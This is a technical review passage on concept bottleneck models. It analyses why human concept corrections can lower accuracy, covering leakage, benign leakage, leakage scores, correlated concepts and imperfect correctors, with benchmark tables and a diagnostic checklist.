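Correcting all seven concepts could lower V-CEM's accuracy on clean CelebA faces, even if every correction is right. The model's uncorrected vectors supply information that the concepts lack, and each correction replaces one of these vectors with a constant. Correcting all seven would therefore leave the model with only the information in the concepts. The published curves can't show whether accuracy would fall, because the experimenters left correctly predicted concepts alone, and those made up about 83% of the total.

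The information-bottleneck penalty reduces leakage but doesn't stop missing concepts from causing it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports an impurity score that measures how much each concept's representation reveals about the other concepts. For a jointly trained CBM with all the bird concepts, the penalty lowered this score from 4.7 to 2.0. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the penalised model scored 13.2, almost three times the unpenalised model's score with the full set.

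The mixture of experts and the Res-SCBM can both exceed the accuracy that the concepts alone allow because their labels also depend on a limited amount of other information from the input. This is one bit with two experts and up to 20 bits with the Res-SCBM's 20 residual units. Allowing more bits can separate more species that share the same concepts, but it also gives noise more ways to change the label after a person has corrected every concept.

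## Is leaked information always to blame when corrections fail?

Corrections can lower accuracy even on clean, familiar images. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected all nine concepts on clean AwA2-Incomplete photographs, a plain CBM's accuracy fell from 76.28% to 69.63%. On clean CUB-Incomplete photographs, correcting every concept lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 48.88% to 29.29%. Leakage poisoning cannot explain either drop, because the images were familiar and the bottleneck held no information from the photograph once every concept had been corrected.

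### What a correction deletes

The CBM in that test passed probabilities to its label predictor f, and the experimenters had trained its two parts jointly. Judging by the reference classifier, the true values of the nine animal concepts allow about 76.4% accuracy. The CBM came close to that accuracy before any correction, even though some of its concept predictions were wrong. So f was probably using extra information in the exact probabilities.

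For example, suppose two equally common animals have the same true values for all nine concepts, and f tells them apart only because the predicted value for "solitary" is 0.97 for one and 0.80 for the other. If a human correctly answers "yes" for both, both values become 1, and accuracy on the pair falls from 100% to 50%.

Deleting leaked information can lower accuracy to what the concepts allow, but the CBM ended almost seven points below that, so its f must also have made poor use of plain zeros and ones. A ProbCBM reached 75.6% with the same nine answers.

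The post-hoc CBM is a more extreme case. Its concept scores on CUB-Incomplete predicted the concepts poorly, with a mean ROC-AUC of 61.6%, where guessing gives 50%. But the 22 scores still carried information about the photograph, and the label predictor used them to identify the species almost half the time. Correcting the concepts replaces each score with one of two constants. These constants encode all 22 true answers, from which the reference classifier gets 87.6%, but the label predictor had learned its weights on the original scores. Accuracy before correction varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and the drop after correction was almost twice that.

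*Measuring What Matters* found similar losses on real images. It compared CBMs trained on human concept labels with label-free CBMs, whose concept labels come from a vision-language model. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, corrections raised the CBM trained on human labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% with up to two concepts corrected, and ended at 68.8%. On 25 bird species from CUB, a full set of corrections lowered the label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%, though that figure comes from a single training run.

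In these failures, the harm comes from removing leaked information, which is the reverse of poisoning. A design that kept the information after a correction would avoid the loss on familiar images, and this is one argument for tolerating leakage.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are nearly always incomplete in practice, and cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. A useful model must therefore let some information about the label bypass the concepts, and researchers should try to control this leakage instead of eliminating it.

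The argument depends on a definition of benign leakage. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part that a correction overwrites, C̄_i, and a residual that it leaves alone, R_i. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals hold everything that the photograph reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where −i means all the concepts except i. The part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

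To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term called L_int to the training loss. It is the label error after a correction of every concept. The fully corrected bottleneck consists of the true concepts C and the residuals R, so with the best possible f this error is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data determine H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the concepts. Training can therefore lower the error only by raising I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. The derivation assumes that corrections overwrite only the concept part and that f is flexible enough.

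Localisation is much harder to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it arises as a by-product, because networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works. If training repeatedly puts the true value of "red breast" in one place, reading it there is simpler than working it out again from the photograph and storing it elsewhere.

The strongest evidence comes from a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts of CUB-Incomplete. Models of this type had barely responded to corrections, but this one responded strongly when trained with a heavy weight on L_int. Its accuracy before any correction was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a CBM whose f was trained only on true concept values, though the two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

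Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights each model gave to each species. On average, the hybrid CBM shared 4.3 of the five with the CBM. Two CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5 with each other, and a hybrid CBM trained without L_int shared only 2.0. So L_int seems to have made f use the concepts much as a leak-free model does.

In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with true concept values during training, without penalising the network for wrong concept predictions. Correcting those units then raised the network's accuracy. The units had also learned to predict their concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8%.

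This is good evidence that a model can leak heavily and still accept corrections, but only on familiar photographs. L_int uses training images to train a model to get as much label information as possible from the residuals. Under a shift, the residuals are the part of the bottleneck that noise can affect. MixCEM's comparable loss avoids this by leaving out the residuals.

Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. This is less of a rebuttal than it may appear, because Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the later paper, had already written that no property of the representation alone can make a model correctable. In the proof, f makes the best use of the uncorrected representation. A correction then changes the concept but not the residual, which moves f's errors to other inputs, where they can do more harm. Both papers conclude that f needs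 training on corrected inputs, but they differ on whether training with every concept corrected is enough.

### What leakage scores measure

Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as a threat to interpretability and give guidelines for reducing it. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more information the model's prediction of a concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. It is based on I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y), averaged over the concepts. Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for the information that two concepts carry about each other.

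They link high leakage to poor behaviour under corrections. For example, two of their CBMs had equally perfect predictions, but one fell to about 33% when corrected. In their view, a model that responds badly to corrections probably leaks, though one that responds well may leak too. This allows for cases like Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM.

Part of the dispute comes from counting different things as leakage. Suppose the concept units of a hybrid CBM output exact yes-or-no values and are always right, while its unlabelled units carry a lot of information about the species. CTL and ICL, computed on the concept units, would both be zero. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the unlabelled units as part of the representation, so by that definition the same model leaks, though the leakage may be benign. Almudévar and colleagues' surplus is broader still because it includes information irrelevant to the label,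 such as an object's orientation.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that nobody can test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable without first defining interpretability, and adds that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. This is a reasonable complaint about loose claims, but it doesn't help a person who corrects "red breast" on a noisy photograph and needs to know whether the predicted label will change in response.

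*Measuring What Matters* reports both scores for four designs on its robot benchmark, using the concept set that lacks some foot shapes. One design, the energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM), predicts the label from the image until somebody makes a correction, and from the concept values after that. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after perfect corrections.

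| Model | CTL | ICL | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −1.5 | +10.3 |
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | +5.9 | +8.1 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −1.4 | 0.0 |

With all concepts corrected, the models that leaked less gained more, as Parisini and colleagues would expect. This is weak support, because there are only four models, the leakage scores come from one training run, and the ECBM and the CBM started with the lowest accuracy. The pattern doesn't hold after a single correction, when the ECBM did no better than ProbCBM despite having almost no measured leakage. Its leakage scores are low because its initial prediction bypasses the concepts, which neither score measures.

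Leakage scores are also hard to check for accuracy, since nobody knows the true amount of leakage in a model trained on photographs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes artificial data for testing them. A small network generates each label from the true concepts and a separate leakage term, and two settings control how much of the input reaches the label through the leakage term.

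### Correcting one of several related concepts

A correction can also do harm in a model with no leakage and a complete concept set. Verghese and colleagues point out that if a person corrects only one of several related concepts, f may receive a combination of concept values that was rare or absent in its training data.

Suppose a CBM processes an image of a crow and outputs an uncertain value of 0.4 for each of "black wings", "black back" and "black tail". The score for "crow" is 2 × wings + 2 × back + 2 × tail, which comes to 2.4. Another species has black wings but a pale back and tail, and its score is 4 × wings − 2 × back − 2 × tail + 2.3, which comes to 2.3. The model therefore predicts "crow". A person then corrects "black wings" to 1, which raises the crow's score to 3.6 and the other species' score to 4.7. The model now predicts the wrong species, even though the correction was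 accurate. If the person also corrects the back and tail to 1, the scores become 6 and 2.3, and the model predicts "crow" again.

Correcting by group doesn't prevent this, because a group holds alternatives for a single feature, such as the possible wing colours. Stochastic concept bottleneck models (SCBMs) deal with it by updating the uncorrected concepts in the way that the Res-SCBM updates its residual units. When a person corrects concept i, the average score of every other concept j changes:

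new score_j = score_j + (cov_ij / var_i) × (corrected score_i − score_i)

Here cov_ij is the covariance of the two scores and var_i is the variance of the corrected one. In the crow example, a probability of 40% corresponds to a score of −0.4, and a firm "yes" corresponds to about 4.6. If the ratio is 0.8, correcting the wings raises the scores for the back and tail by 4.0 each, which raises their probabilities from 40% to 97%. The crow wins by about 5.9 to 2.4 after this single correction.

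Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, added such covariances to a trained CBM without changing the rest of the model. They tested it on the full set of bird concepts, correcting the most uncertain ones first. Average accuracy over the intervention curve was 95.5% for the plain CBM, 96.7% for an SCBM trained from scratch and 96.8% for the post-hoc version. Training the added part took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the CBM.

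The gain is small partly because the plain CBM already did very well when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. CUB also suits the method, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, which makes the relations between concepts unusually regular. Hoffmann and colleagues used only this dataset, and only familiar images. On a noisy photograph, the update would start from wrong scores. If the shift also changed which features occur together, the covariances learned in training could produce wrong updates. Once a person has corrected every concept, the update has nothing left to change.

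Verghese and colleagues change the training instead. They simulated a task with five labelled concepts and several hidden ones, and checked all 120 orders in which a person might correct the five. In a hybrid CBM trained without any protection against harmful corrections, 84% of the orders raised the label error at some point. Harm became more common as the hidden concepts mattered more to the label. Adding L_int made correcting all five concepts helpful on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Penalizing each harmful step reduced the worst harm from these partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

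On real birds, the protection made the concept predictions slightly less accurate. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int and fell only to 0.146 with both terms.

### Corrections that the label predictor cannot use

ProbCBM often fails to respond when a person corrects a concept that it can't detect, because its stored vectors for "present" and "absent" are then nearly identical. *Measuring What Matters* traces this to training, which fits the two vectors to the concept detector rather than to the label.

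Other designs avoid this on the same benchmark. A CBM can train f on true concept values, so a corrected value is the kind of input f has learned from. A CEM makes random corrections during training, so the label error shapes each concept's two vectors, even if the model cannot detect the concept. In a version of the task where 87.5% of the robots belong to one type, correcting up to three concepts per robot took the CBM from 83.9% to 96.6% and the CEM from 86.4% to 93.3%. ProbCBM barely changed, going from 87.5% to 87.2%.

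A developer's own choices can have the same effect. In the benchmark's main task, having knees counts against one robot type, but the detector cannot reliably tell whether a robot has them. The researchers trained a CBM in which this concept could not have a negative weight, a rule a practitioner might impose after seeing knees on robots of both types. The weight ended up at zero, so a person's answer about the knees no longer affected the label. Accuracy before corrections improved because the model no longer used the unreliable knee predictions, but correcting every concept added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the rule.

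### When the person is wrong

Benchmarks nearly always use the dataset's own labels as corrections, so their curves show what a perfect corrector could achieve. If a person answers 22 questions about each blurred bird and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, all 22 answers will be right for only about a third of the birds.

The two imperfect correctors in the robot benchmark are a simulated expert, who is right 80% of the time on each concept, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small 2025 language model that answers from a picture of the robot. The table shows a CBM's accuracy when its concepts are the ones that determine the robot's type. In the corrected columns, the procedure selected the robots whose label was most likely to change and replaced all of their concept values.

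| Task | No corrections | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| One type is rare | 83.9% | 97.3% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

The 87.5% in the bottom row is no better than always naming the common type.

The expert and the language model each got about 80% of answers right in the main task. But averaged over the number of corrections, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect answers, and the language model's achieved 11%. The language model made many of its mistakes on knees, which needed correcting more often than anything else and which it got right half the time. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, accuracy with up to one correction per robot rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert. Current language models may well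 be better at spotting knees, but the finding that the distribution of mistakes matters doesn't depend on that.

A correction helps on average only if the person is more reliable than the model on that concept. Someone who is right 80% of the time will do harm by overruling a model that is right 95% of the time. If noise reduces the model to guessing and the person to 70% accuracy, the person's corrections help, but far less than a benchmark with perfect labels would suggest.

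The robot benchmark also comes closest to testing imperfect correctors on unfamiliar inputs, because 40% of the test robots in its main task have a foot shape that was absent from training. However, the results for the expert and the language model are not reported separately for those robots. The simulated expert is right 80% of the time regardless of how unfamiliar the robot looks, and a new foot shape is no harder to see than an old one. A limited search found no study in which a distribution shift made the concepts harder for the corrector to read.

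### Telling the causes apart

*Measuring What Matters* also introduces a simple test for one of these causes. The test "corrects" a model with its own answers, rounding each predicted probability to yes or no. No concept changes from present to absent or back, so any change in accuracy must come from the replacement itself. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections.

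| Concepts | Model | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that determine the type | CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| | CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| | ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Labelled by a vision-language model | Label-free CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| | CEM | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| | ProbCBM | −13.8 | −9.7 |

The label-free CBM lost almost as much when given its own rounded answers as when given the true ones, so most of its loss came from deleting the exact scores. The researchers attribute such losses to leakage, but some of the deleted information may be legitimate. A score of 0.55 represents uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and f loses that information when the score is rounded to 1. Repeating the test only on confident predictions would help separate leakage from legitimate uncertainty.

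A developer who wants to know why corrections fail in a particular model could start with this test on clean images and then go on to four others:

1. Correct every concept on clean images, and compare the accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the true concept values. If the model does worse, its label predictor makes poor use of right answers. Switching one concept at a time between "yes" and "no" will show which answers barely move the class scores, as with ProbCBM's undetectable concepts.
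2. Correct the concepts gradually, in many different orders. If accuracy dips partway and recovers by the end, the likely cause is an unusual mixture of corrected and uncorrected values.
3. Correct every concept on shifted images that show the same objects as the clean ones. Any further loss must come from information that survives the corrections. If accuracy recovers when the developer replaces the surviving vectors or unlabelled units with their training averages for the same concept values, the cause is leakage poisoning.
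4. Replace the perfect labels with the answers of people who see only the shifted images. Whatever accuracy this costs is due to the people's mistakes, and changing how the model handles leakage won't make a hidden concept visible to them.
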